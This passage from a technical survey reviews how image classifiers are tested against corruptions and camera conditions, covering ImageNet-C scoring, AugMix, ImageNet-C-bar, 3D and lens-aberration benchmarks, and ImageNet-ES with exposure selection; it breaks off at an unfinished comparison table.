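From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error almost halved and mean corruption error (mCE) fell by nearly a quarter. But ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy to corruption as AlexNet did. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the drop in mCE and that robustness itself had barely changed.

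However, the average of 105 combines very different results for different corruptions. ResNet-50 had clearly improved on brightness and fog, with relative errors of 62 and 79, but its relative error was 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic distortion. Its relative error for noise was close to the average, at 104 to 107.

The ceiling on error rates also affects relative scores. AlexNet already got 88.6% of pictures wrong in Gaussian noise, up 45 points from 43.5% on clean pictures. If a network with ResNet-50's clean error did exactly as badly in noise, its error would rise by 65 points and its relative score would be 143. Error has more room to rise in accurate models, so a relative score near 100 is a somewhat better result than it sounds.

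Newer designs broke the pattern. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with many parallel branches, had a clean error of 22.9%, close to ResNet-50's, but an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. A larger ResNeXt had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

A suite of corruptions can reveal harm that a test with only noisy pictures would miss. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a denoiser in front of ResNet-50, the model's mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the denoiser removed fine detail from pictures that had little noise, which outweighed any gains on the noisy ones.

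### What the ranking depends on

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes the corruptions more comparable, since AlexNet got 92.3% of pictures wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% when the brightness changed. It also gives the corruptions different weights, so one point of error on brightness adds 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one point on impulse noise. The weights differ more in the relative score. AlexNet lost just 13 points to brightness and 45 to Gaussian noise, so a point lost to brightness counts about 3.5 times as much as a point lost to Gaussian noise.

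Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any reference model would do, including an imaginary one that is always wrong. With that imaginary model, the mCE is just the average error. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) doesn't use AlexNet as a reference and instead reports mean accuracy over all 19 corruptions (the main 15 and the extra four), so readers can't compare its numbers with an mCE.

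The reference seems to matter mainly when models have similar scores. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the transformer Swin-S had a slightly worse mCE than a web-trained ViT-B/16 (50.5 against 50.3) but slightly higher average accuracy (60.4% against 60.3%). Switching from mCE to relative error makes a bigger difference. ResNet-152 had a better mCE than the small network CoAtNet-nano (57.0 against 60.3) but a worse relative error (79.5 against 72.3). CoAtNet-nano was less accurate on clean images, so its accuracy had less room to drop.

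Networks with the same name can have different scores. The ResNet-50 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark had an mCE of 68.0, almost nine points better than the 2019 ResNet-50, and was also more accurate on clean pictures.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness with weights that reflect how often each corruption occurs, but the mCE weights all corruptions equally. Frost on the lens counts as much as JPEG compression, and noise makes up a fifth of the score whether the camera is used at night or in a bright studio. The suite also applies one corruption at a time, while a picture taken at dusk from a moving car is likely to be noisy, blurred and compressed. A later dataset described by Wang and colleagues, CCC, combines corruptions in pairs.

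Nobody calibrated the severity levels of different corruptions against each other, so the same level can do very different amounts of damage. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) studies classifiers that return a set of possible classes, with a cut-off chosen on clean pictures so that the set usually includes the right one. At severity 5, the set included the right class for 74.6% of pictures with altered brightness but only 5.3% of pictures with reduced contrast. For contrast, three quarters of the sets were empty. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that, with CLIP, Gaussian noise did visible damage from severity 3 and shot noise only from severity 4.

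Sometimes the five severity levels aren't steps along one scale. In YAMLE's copy of the code, levels 1 and 2 of the saturation corruption reduce a picture's colour saturation, and levels 3 to 5 increase it. An average over the five levels is still a usable summary, but "robust up to severity 3" means something different for every corruption.

### Steady predictions in ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich released a second dataset, ImageNet-P, to test whether predictions stay the same under very small changes. Each photograph becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames in which it gradually gets brighter, tilts, slides sideways or changes in one of seven other ways. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that get different predictions. For m sequences of n frames,

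FP = [1/(m(n − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ 1( f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) ), with j running from 2 to n

where 1(·) is 1 if the predictions differ and 0 if they match. For noise, each frame has fresh noise, so the comparison is with the clean first frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives a flip rate, and the average over the ten kinds of change is the mean flip rate.

When the picture slowly changed size, ResNet-18 changed its prediction between 15.6% of neighbouring frames, or four or five times in a 30-frame sequence. Steadiness is separate from accuracy under corruption. For example, VGG-19 had a worse mean corruption error (mCE) than ResNet-18 but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

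### AugMix

A public test set with a single headline score gives researchers something to improve, and data augmentation turned out to be an effective way to do it. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed one of the most widely used methods. For each training picture x, it works as follows:

1. Build three altered copies. Each goes through a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels.
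2. Average the copies with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original, using another random weight m:

x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable. Averaging several short chains gives variety while keeping the result close to the original.

The training also includes a consistency term. The network processes the original and two AugMix versions, giving three sets of class probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ with average M. The loss is

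L(p₁, y) + λ · ⅓[KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M)]

where L is the usual classification loss, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the term. The bracket is zero only when the three predictions agree.

Hendrycks and colleagues followed the rule about ImageNet-C by removing the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations from their list and adding no noise or blur. Averaged over four networks, AugMix reduced error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%. The best rival method, which blends pairs of training pictures, reached 23.5%. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) combined AugMix with DeepAugment, which alters a picture's representation inside a neural network. On ImageNet-C, the combination did better than training on 1,000 times as many labelled pictures.

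### Close to the test without touching it

Excluding the test corruptions by name may not keep them out of training. For example, if a row of five pixels has one bright dot (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), averaging the row with copies shifted one pixel left and one pixel right gives 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0. This is a small motion blur made entirely from permitted operations.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks on overlaid copies of each picture, using one type of operation per network. Geometric operations such as shifting clearly improved accuracy under motion blur, but colour operations did not help.

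To study the effect in general, they needed a way to measure how similar two transformations are. They took a network with ordinary training and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers g(x) from which it computes the class scores. A transformation t then gets a position in that space:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

The position of a transformation t is the average shift it causes in the network's representation of an image. Two transformations are similar if their positions are close together.

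An augmentation method produces many different transformations, so it occupies a cloud of points. The distance from the centre of this cloud to the centre of the corruption predicts errors badly. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the distance between centres grew steadily as they reduced the share of impulse noise. But the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero, apparently because a network needs only a few relevant examples.

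They therefore proposed the minimal sample distance, or MSD, which looks only at the nearest point in the cloud:

MSD = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖

A is a large random sample from the augmentation method, and the average is over random versions of the corruption c. In an invented two-dimensional example, the corruption is at (4, 0) and three augmentations are at (4, 1), (−4, 0) and (0, 5). The centre of the augmentations is (0, 2), about 4.5 from the corruption, but the MSD is 1.

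Mintun and colleagues took nine basic operations (five geometric, four on colour) and trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets. For every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they compared the ranking of the subsets by MSD with their ranking by error. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions:

| Corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
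| Impulse noise | 0.90 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 |
| Shot noise | 0.83 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.76 |
| Fog | 0.68 |
| Pixelation | 0.35 |
| JPEG compression | 0.33 |
| Brightness | 0.27 |

Much of the 0.90 correlation could come from a single operation, "solarize", which inverts bright pixels. Subsets that include it are much closer to impulse noise than subsets that don't. Mintun and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They drew 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained on selected groups. About 1,000 chosen at random were enough to match the full method. About 100 of the nearest were enough to beat it, but only by around one point. Training on the farthest was about five points worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from transformations close to the test corruptions, and including the others did little harm.

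### A suite of unfamiliar corruptions

If methods succeed because they come close to ImageNet-C, they should lose some of their advantage on corruptions far from it. Mintun and colleagues built a suite of such corruptions, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"). They started with 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online. They then sampled 100,000 candidate suites of ten corruptions each, keeping only suites on which an ordinary network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. In each candidate, they measured the distance from every corruption to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C. Finally, they selected the ten corruptions that contributed most to these distances.

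Matching the difficulty matters because the most distant corruptions would otherwise tend to be the most destructive. Mintun and colleagues also fixed the procedure before looking at any augmentation results, so they did not pick corruptions to make particular methods perform poorly.

Six of the ten corruptions are types of noise with much more structure than Gaussian noise. Perlin noise adds smooth random blotches, like those used to draw clouds in computer graphics, and plasma noise adds another flowing pattern. Brown noise has most of its energy at low frequencies. Single-frequency noise is one striped wave, and concentric sine waves form rings. "Blue noise sample" scatters dark pixels over the picture. The other four corruptions are a checkerboard that hides part of the scene, two kinds of sparkles, and the distortion seen through rippling water.

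The last two columns below show how many points of error each method removes compared with ordinary training.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Advantage on C | Advantage on C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
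| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Stylized ImageNet repaints the training pictures in other artistic styles, and Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a random square. The adversarial noise row uses the version of Rusak and colleagues' method with noise correlated over 3 × 3 pixels. For that row and the two with DeepAugment, Mintun and colleagues used networks that had already been trained with different settings, so the comparison with ordinary training is less exact.

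Every method lost part of its advantage. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were tied on ImageNet-C, so those results gave no reason to prefer AugMix, but Patch Gaussian kept an eighth of its advantage while AugMix kept 60%.

The errors on the six noises show where training on noise stops helping:

| Noise | Ordinary | Patch Gaussian | Adversarial noise | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 68.6% | 60.3% | 35.8% | 34.9% |
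| Single frequency | 79.0% | 76.7% | 63.7% | 48.0% |
| Concentric waves | 84.7% | 82.1% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| Plasma | 71.7% | 74.1% | 75.5% | 67.9% |
| Brown | 37.5% | 38.9% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| Perlin | 34.3% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% |

Both noise-trained networks did better than the ordinary one on the first three and slightly worse on plasma, brown and Perlin noise. This fits the frequency trade-off that Yin and colleagues found, at least for the smooth brown and Perlin patterns. "Robust to noise" is therefore too broad a description of a network that has learned to handle independent pixel noise.

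The losses on the new suite could have looked much worse with a slightly different choice of ten corruptions. Without blue noise sample and checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of about 57%, no better than ordinary training, and AugMix would have had an error of 54.3%.

Mintun and colleagues also checked whether ImageNet-C̄ is simply harder in a way that doesn't show up when testing ordinary networks. They tested five models whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation. Two did about a point worse or the same on the new suite, and three did two to three points better.

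### How far does robustness carry over?

Mintun and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over between similar corruptions, but inconsistently and usually poorly to dissimilar ones. They recommend broad augmentation because a wide variety of operations is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. They also liken a suite of corruptions to a dataset, with each corruption as one example, so ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples. By the same analogy, researchers should tune on one set of corruptions and test on a very different one. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C don't work well for this because they resemble the main 15.

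*BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on the 15 main corruptions and tests the second on the extra four. This reverses the original protocol and mostly measures transfer between similar corruptions, such as from Gaussian noise to speckle noise.

Similarity between corruptions has to mean similarity to the network, which people judge poorly. *VITA* (2022) cites an earlier finding that networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform noise, although people could not tell the two apart. The distance measure also makes mistakes. It placed the "blue noise sample" corruption far from everything in ImageNet-C, but every method in the comparison improved robustness to it, probably because its scattered dark pixels resemble impulse noise.

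Later evidence supports part of the conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested 24 networks trained on ImageNet on both suites and scored them relative to AlexNet on each. Ten had a lower mCE on ImageNet-C̄ and 14 had a higher one, so performance did not generally collapse, which matches what Mintun and colleagues had found for models that don't depend on augmentation. But the networks' ranking still depended on the suite. The transformer VOLO-D5 did better than MViTv2-B on ImageNet-C (an mCE of 42.9 against 44.5) and much worse on ImageNet-C̄ (45.1 against 39.2).

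The more specific claim that augmentation methods overfit to ImageNet-C has been tested less than its frequent repetition suggests. Muthukumar and colleagues repeat the warning, citing the 2021 paper. Wang and colleagues collected published results for more than 20 methods designed to improve robustness and found that their developers had analysed them only on ImageNet-C. PRIME, a newer augmentation method, has an mCE of 57.5, compared with 64.9 for AugMix combined with Stylized ImageNet. We can't tell from these scores how much of that lead would remain on a different set of corruptions.

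## Can tests reproduce the physics of lenses, scenes and cameras?

Most corruptions in ImageNet-C apply the same operation to a dog in the foreground and a hill on the horizon, because an ordinary image file doesn't record distance. In a real photograph, fog, focus and motion blur depend on distance, the shape of the blur depends on the lens, and brightness and noise depend on the camera's settings. Some researchers have added this physics to their simulations, and others have taken new photographs under deliberately bad conditions.

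### Fog, focus and motion that depend on distance

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) proposes 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance to each point in the scene. The fog corruption follows the standard optical model:

I = R·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

R is the clean value of a pixel, I its value in fog, A the brightness of the fog itself, d the distance and β the thickness of the fog. The quantity t is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera. Take β = 0.05 per metre and A = 0.9, and suppose the scene contains dark patches (0.1) and light patches (0.8) at three distances:

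| Distance | Light that gets through | Dark patch | Light patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 78% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 20 m | 37% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 60 m | 5% | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The contrast between the patches falls by the same fraction as the light, so most of it remains at 5 metres and almost none at 60. The heaviest fog in ImageNet-C leaves about a quarter of the contrast at every distance. A dog at 5 metres therefore loses far more contrast in ImageNet-C than in this fog, and a distant hill loses less.

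Kar and colleagues simulate focus by splitting the scene into layers by distance, blurring each layer by its own amount and recombining them. For a simple lens, the width of the blur is roughly proportional to |1/d − 1/d₀|, where d is the object's distance and d₀ is the distance in focus. If the lens is focused at 2 metres, an object at 1 metre and a mountain on the horizon are equally blurred, and an object at 4 metres is half as blurred. The defocus corruption in ImageNet-C, by contrast, blurs everything equally, including the subject.

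To simulate motion blur, the program turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera along a short path, and renders the view from several positions. It fills the gaps that appear behind foreground objects and then combines the views. When a camera moves sideways, an object at 1 metre leaves a streak ten times as long as one at 10 metres. Uniform blur is therefore wrong for a camera on a moving car, but it is about right for a camera that turns slightly on the spot, because turning shifts near and far objects by about the same amount.

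Some of the other corruptions need a full 3D model of a room, which lets a tester add lamps that cast proper shadows or move the viewpoint until a plant hides the fridge. One segmentation model outlined fridges equally well until half the fridge was hidden, but its performance on couches fell steadily from the start.

### How much does the geometry add?

Kar and colleagues applied 14 of the corruptions at five severities to 16,000 pictures, producing about a million corrupted pictures. They set the severities using structural similarity (SSIM), a score for how alike two pictures look. Each 3D corruption with a counterpart in ImageNet-C had the same average SSIM as that counterpart at each severity.

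Most of their tests used networks that estimate surface normals, the direction each visible surface faces. The table compares three versions of one transformer. The first three numeric columns give the average pixel error multiplied by 100, and the last gives an angular error.

| Training | Flat corruptions | 3D corruptions | Refocused pictures | Uncorrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
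| With flat corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| With flat and 3D corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Training on flat corruptions cut the error on flat corruptions by 10% but on 3D ones by only 3%. Adding 3D corruptions to the training reduced both errors by a further 8% or 9%. The largest improvement was on refocused pictures, which Kar and colleagues made with After Effects, a commercial effects program. But refocusing was one of the three kinds of 3D corruption used in training, so this improvement partly reflects training on the same kind of corruption.

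On average, the ordinary network had a slightly lower error on the 3D corruptions than on the flat ones. Its errors had a mean correlation of 0.32 between pairs of flat corruptions, 0.28 between pairs of 3D corruptions, and 0.30 between one of each. By that measure, a typical 3D corruption adds about as much new information to a suite as another flat one would.

The evidence for realism is indirect because it compares one simulation with another. On 200 pictures, the network's errors under the simulated focus effects had a correlation of 0.80 with its errors on versions made in After Effects, a more careful simulation. The correlation was lower for the defocus blur in ImageNet-C. Kar and colleagues used After Effects because labelled photographs with real corruptions are scarce and expensive.

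ImageNet has no distance measurements, so ImageNet-3DCC uses distances estimated by another network. A test of this substitution corrupted 1,280 pictures of scanned rooms twice, once with the true distances and once with the estimates. Errors on the two versions correlated at 0.90 for near focus, 0.78 for fog and 0.69 for far focus, so the estimates work better for near focus than for the other two.

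Robust classifiers ranked broadly the same on ImageNet-3DCC as on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. For example, training on adversarial noise beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only tied with it on ImageNet-3DCC. Mintun and colleagues had found a similar shift on their suite of unfamiliar corruptions, where AugMix outperformed adversarial noise training.

### The shape of a lens's blur

The layered blur still assumes a simple lens. A real lens turns a single point of light into a small patch called the point spread function (PSF). Replacing every point in the scene with a copy of this patch, an operation called convolution, produces a blurred photograph. ImageNet-C uses a uniform disc for defocus, but real lenses have aberrations, flaws that make the patch lopsided, stretched or different in each colour. Cheap lenses usually have more of them, and heat can make them worse.

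Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built a benchmark of such blurs called OpticsBench. They compute each PSF from the light waves in the lens opening:

1. Start with a circular opening. With a perfect lens, the waves across the opening are all in step.
2. Delay the waves by a pattern W that varies across the opening. The patterns are Zernike polynomials, a standard set of shapes on a disc, and each one corresponds to a particular kind of aberration.
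3. Take the Fourier transform and square its size. Apart from scaling, h = |F{P · exp(−2πiW/λ)}|², where h is the PSF, P is 1 inside the opening and 0 outside, and λ is the wavelength.
4. Repeat for red, green and blue, scale each PSF so that the picture keeps its brightness, and convolve.

The benchmark has four corruptions, each made from two of the patterns:

| Corruption | Effect on a point of light |
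|---|---|
| Astigmatism | Stretches it, because lines in one direction focus at a different distance from lines at right angles to them |
| Coma | Gives it a tail on one side, like a comet |
| Trefoil | Pulls it into three points |
| Defocus and spherical aberration | Spreads it into a round patch or a bright core with a halo |

Blur shapes can be compared fairly only if they blur by similar amounts, so Müller and colleagues matched each kernel (the grid of numbers that stores a PSF) to the disc at the same severity in ImageNet-C. They started with a guess and adjusted the strength of the aberration in steps of a tenth of a wavelength. At each step they compared how much contrast the two kernels preserved at different spatial frequencies, along four directions. They also compared two standard test charts blurred with each kernel, then kept the best overall fit.

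The match seems good at medium severity and looser at the highest severity. One network, a DenseNet-161 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, scored between 27% and 32% on all four aberrations and the disc at severity 3. At severity 5, it scored about 21% under coma and trefoil, 14% under the disc and 12% under astigmatism.

### New rankings for 70 networks

Müller and colleagues ran 70 pretrained networks on a million blurred ImageNet pictures and compared the networks' ranking under each aberration with their ranking under disc blur. The average Kendall's τ was 0.276. This is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a network that beats another under disc blur has about a 64% chance of also beating it under a matched aberration, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

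Each accuracy comes from 50,000 pictures and has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, so chance probably explains little of the changes in ranking. The ranking was more stable at the top, where vision transformers were always among the best five. But a developer choosing between two mid-ranked networks for a camera with a mediocre lens would learn little from the defocus score in ImageNet-C.

At severity 3, training on the optical kernels raised the DenseNet's accuracy by 28 to 30 points on the four aberrations and by 18 points on the disc, which it had not trained on. It also raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 10% to 25% and on fog from 37% to 50%. These networks were trained with no other augmentation, so they had plenty of room to improve.

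OpticsBench still simplifies real lenses. It applies one PSF to the whole picture, although a real PSF changes from the centre to the edge. It also mostly applies aberrations separately, whereas real lenses combine them. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest kernels are larger than one would expect for a whole photograph. These kernels may be realistic for a pedestrian who occupies a few dozen pixels of a larger picture.

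### Known lenses and complete simulations

In 2025, Müller and colleagues extended their tests to object detection, where a network has to find objects as well as name them, and where small, distant objects matter most. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon, 2025), a study at General Motors, suggests that the result depends heavily on whether the detector has trained with the lens being tested. The study compared four shapes of lens opening: a circle, a plus sign, a vertical slit and a horizontal slit. It started from about 41,000 computer-generated street scenes with exact distances, and calculated the blur for 19 distances from 10 to 100 metres.

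They then trained 80 small detectors, five for each combination of opening shape and noise level, and tested each on pictures with the same opening and noise. The shape made no statistically significant difference to precision, even though the plus-shaped opening gave sharper pictures than the circle. The strongest noise level reduced precision for every shape. Five detectors per combination could easily have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that training on a lens's blur can help a network cope with it, whereas the low scores on OpticsBench came from networks that hadn't been trained on the blur.

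Lee, Kim and Cho (2026), in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, combine most of these ingredients. They trace rays through 700 published designs for photographic lenses, compute a PSF for each distance and position in the frame, blur the scene in layers, and simulate the sensor noise and the camera's processing. They use the result to train networks that remove blur, and tested what each ingredient contributes by leaving it out. The scores are for real blurred photographs, in decibels of PSNR:

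| Training pictures | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Full simulation | 24.74 dB |
| Same distance for the whole scene | 24.54 dB |
| No camera processing or noise | 23.49 dB |
| Gaussian blur of matched size instead of real lens shapes | 22.34 dB |

Leaving out the lens shapes raised the squared error by about 74%, while leaving out the distances raised it by only 5% but left visible flaws at edges where the focus changes abruptly. This ordering may not hold for classifiers, which perform a different task, but it suggests that blur with correct geometry and a crude lens may be less realistic than it looks.

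### Photographing a television

A simulation contains only the effects its programmers put in. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, used a real camera instead. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a television in a dark room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES (for "environment and sensor"), has 202,000 photographs.

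They varied the ISO (the gain), the shutter speed (how long the sensor collects light) and the aperture (the size of the lens opening, where a higher f-number means a smaller opening). For the test half of the dataset, they photographed 1,000 pictures at every combination of three values:

| Setting | Values | Brightest relative to darkest |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | 250, 2,000, 16,000 | 64 times |
| Shutter speed | 1/4, 1/60, 1/1,000 second | 250 times |
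| Aperture | f/5, f/9, f/16 | about 10 times |

The camera settings give 27 combinations, and the brightest exposure is about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest. Many of the photographs are therefore almost black or almost white, and some contain too little detail for any model to recognise. Five additional shots of each picture used the camera's automatic exposure.

A slow shutter usually also blurs moving objects, and a wide aperture blurs objects nearer or farther than the point of focus. The ImageNet-ES photographs show a flat, still picture on a television, so neither kind of blur should appear in them. The dataset therefore mainly tests brightness and noise, but the noise and clipped highlights come from a real sensor.

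### When augmentation doesn't carry over

Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with several kinds of augmentation and tested each version on ImageNet-C and on the new photographs:

| Training pictures | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and mirrored | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Also simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Also DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
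| Cropped, resized and mirrored, with half replaced by photographs of the screen | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All of these | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%.

The drop of 1.3 points is too small to prove that the augmentation does harm, because the test has only 1,000 original pictures. The lack of improvement is harder to dismiss, but the fine-tuning also used only 1,000 originals, very few for methods normally applied to a whole training set. Another ResNet-50 in the same study, which had DeepAugment and AugMix as well as pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, averaged 61.4% over the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for a plain ResNet-50. We can't tell how much of that difference came from the augmentation and how much from the extra data. The results suggest that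 a gain on ImageNet-C doesn't guarantee a gain on real exposures.

Training on photographs of the screen helped most, adding about six points. Those photographs were taken with the same camera, television and room as the test, but with different pictures and settings. The gain therefore shows robustness to known equipment, as with the detectors at General Motors.

### Camera settings against model size

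Baek and colleagues then compared models of very different sizes. "Best" in the table is the manual setting that gave the highest accuracy on the test photographs.

| Model | Parameters | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All 27 settings | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
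| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

On this test, a small model with a well-chosen exposure outperformed a much larger one with automatic exposure. EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, scored 83.8% at its best exposure setting, while OpenCLIP-h, an open version of CLIP with about 120 times as many parameters, scored 79.1% with automatic exposure.

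The comparison favours the small model, however. Baek and colleagues chose its setting after testing, using the correct labels, while the large model used automatic exposure. With its setting chosen the same way, OpenCLIP-h reached 94.7%, still 11 points ahead. Picking the best of 27 scores also inflates the top score slightly, though chance can't explain a rise of 32 points. The "Best" column shows how much the right setting could help, but not how a camera could find it without labels.

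The same column can also be used to check whether photographing a screen damages a picture regardless of exposure. At their best settings, OpenCLIP-h lost nothing, DINOv2-g lost half a point and ResNet-50 lost six points, so the screen itself does little harm for strong models.

Most of these models did worse with automatic exposure than they did on average across 27 deliberately extreme settings. Baek and colleagues point out that manufacturers tune automatic exposure to please people. Another possible reason is that a bright screen in a dark room misleads the camera's light meter, in which case the result reflects the test setup more than the camera.

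### From a screen to printed pictures

A television gives off its own light, so lamps in the room barely affect how its picture looks, whereas most objects are visible only because light falls on them. Baek and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. A year later, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) addressed part of it in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* by printing the same 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographing them under six lighting conditions. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

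A printed sheet reflects light as an object does, but it is flat, so it can't cast a shadow on itself, show a highlight that moves with the lamp, or go out of focus at one end. The new dataset therefore addresses the objection about light but not the one about depth.

With automatic exposure, 12 models averaged 34.2% accuracy on the prints, compared with 59.8% on the screen. Automatic exposure still beat a random setting on the prints, which averaged 21.4%, so its poor results on the screen did not generalize to the prints.

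### Letting the model choose the exposure

The same paper proposes Lens, a method for finding a good setting without labels. Lens photographs the scene at several settings, runs the model on every shot, and keeps the shot with the highest confidence, meaning the highest probability that the model gives to any class.

Confidence is a simple measure, but it worked better for choosing shots than the obvious alternatives. Many out-of-distribution detectors, which are meant to flag images unlike the training data, look for unfamiliar objects. On ImageNet-ES, some of the newest detectors accepted badly exposed photographs that the classifier got wrong. A small model, ResNet-18, was 53.4% accurate on shots chosen with one such detector, ViM, compared with 73.8% on shots chosen by confidence.

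The table gives averages over the 12 models, which scored 90.7% on the original pictures:

| How the setting was chosen | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| At random | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One fixed setting for everything, chosen with the labels | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best shot of each picture, chosen with the labels | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens scored about 26 points higher than automatic exposure on both datasets. It did much better than the fixed setting on the screen, but only 1.5 points better on the prints. The fixed setting was also severely handicapped because it had to serve both datasets and all 12 models. The earlier study included 11 of these models, and for each of them the best setting for the screen alone had done better than Lens. A technician who adjusts the camera once for each location might therefore get much of the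 benefit.

The 95.4% in the last row is higher than the accuracy on the originals because it counts a picture as correct if the model gets any of the 27 shots right. With that many attempts, the model will get some pictures right by luck.

Taking all 27 shots takes 2.41 seconds, and the scene must stay still throughout. Baek and colleagues cut this to 0.16 seconds by taking only the 18 quickest shots. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy did not drop on the screen (77.8% before, 78.6% after), but it fell from 39.6% to 31.4% on the prints. Short exposures work better for a television, which emits light, than for a plastic print, which only reflects it. Lens also depends on the model's confidence being a good guide, and a model can be confidently wrong about a bad photograph.

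### Several exposures for CLIP

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, applies the same idea to vision-language models. It tests CLIP as a classifier on both datasets. CLIP scored 87.6% on the original pictures, 49.0% on the screen with automatic exposure and 37.7% on the prints. Choosing one shot with Lens raised the scores to 82.5% on the screen and 61.1% on the prints.

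Their own method combines several shots, keeping those for which CLIP's internal statistics are closest to its statistics for ordinary ImageNet pictures. It then makes altered copies of these shots, discards the copies on which CLIP is least certain, and takes a majority vote. This scored 87.9% on the screen, slightly above the score for the original pictures, and 67.3% on the prints. With only six shots per scene, the scores were 86.7% and 63.8%.

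Im and colleagues also tested whether software edits could replace changes to the camera's settings. They gave seven existing methods that adapt CLIP to each new picture extra copies of the automatically exposed photo, with altered brightness, colour and saturation. Accuracy fell in 13 of 14 comparisons. A likely reason is that overexposure destroys information. If two parts of a white dog both reach the sensor's maximum, darkening the file turns them the same shade of grey, while a shorter exposure would have recorded them as different shades. Similarly, the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C can't fully represent overexposure, because it starts from a properly exposed photograph.

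All of these figures are for classification, so they don't measure the effect of bad exposure on a model that describes a scene or answers questions about it.

### Realism, control and the missing original

The approaches differ in what they leave out and in how easily a tester can trace a mistake to its cause:

| Approach | Realism | Control | Cost | Clean counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
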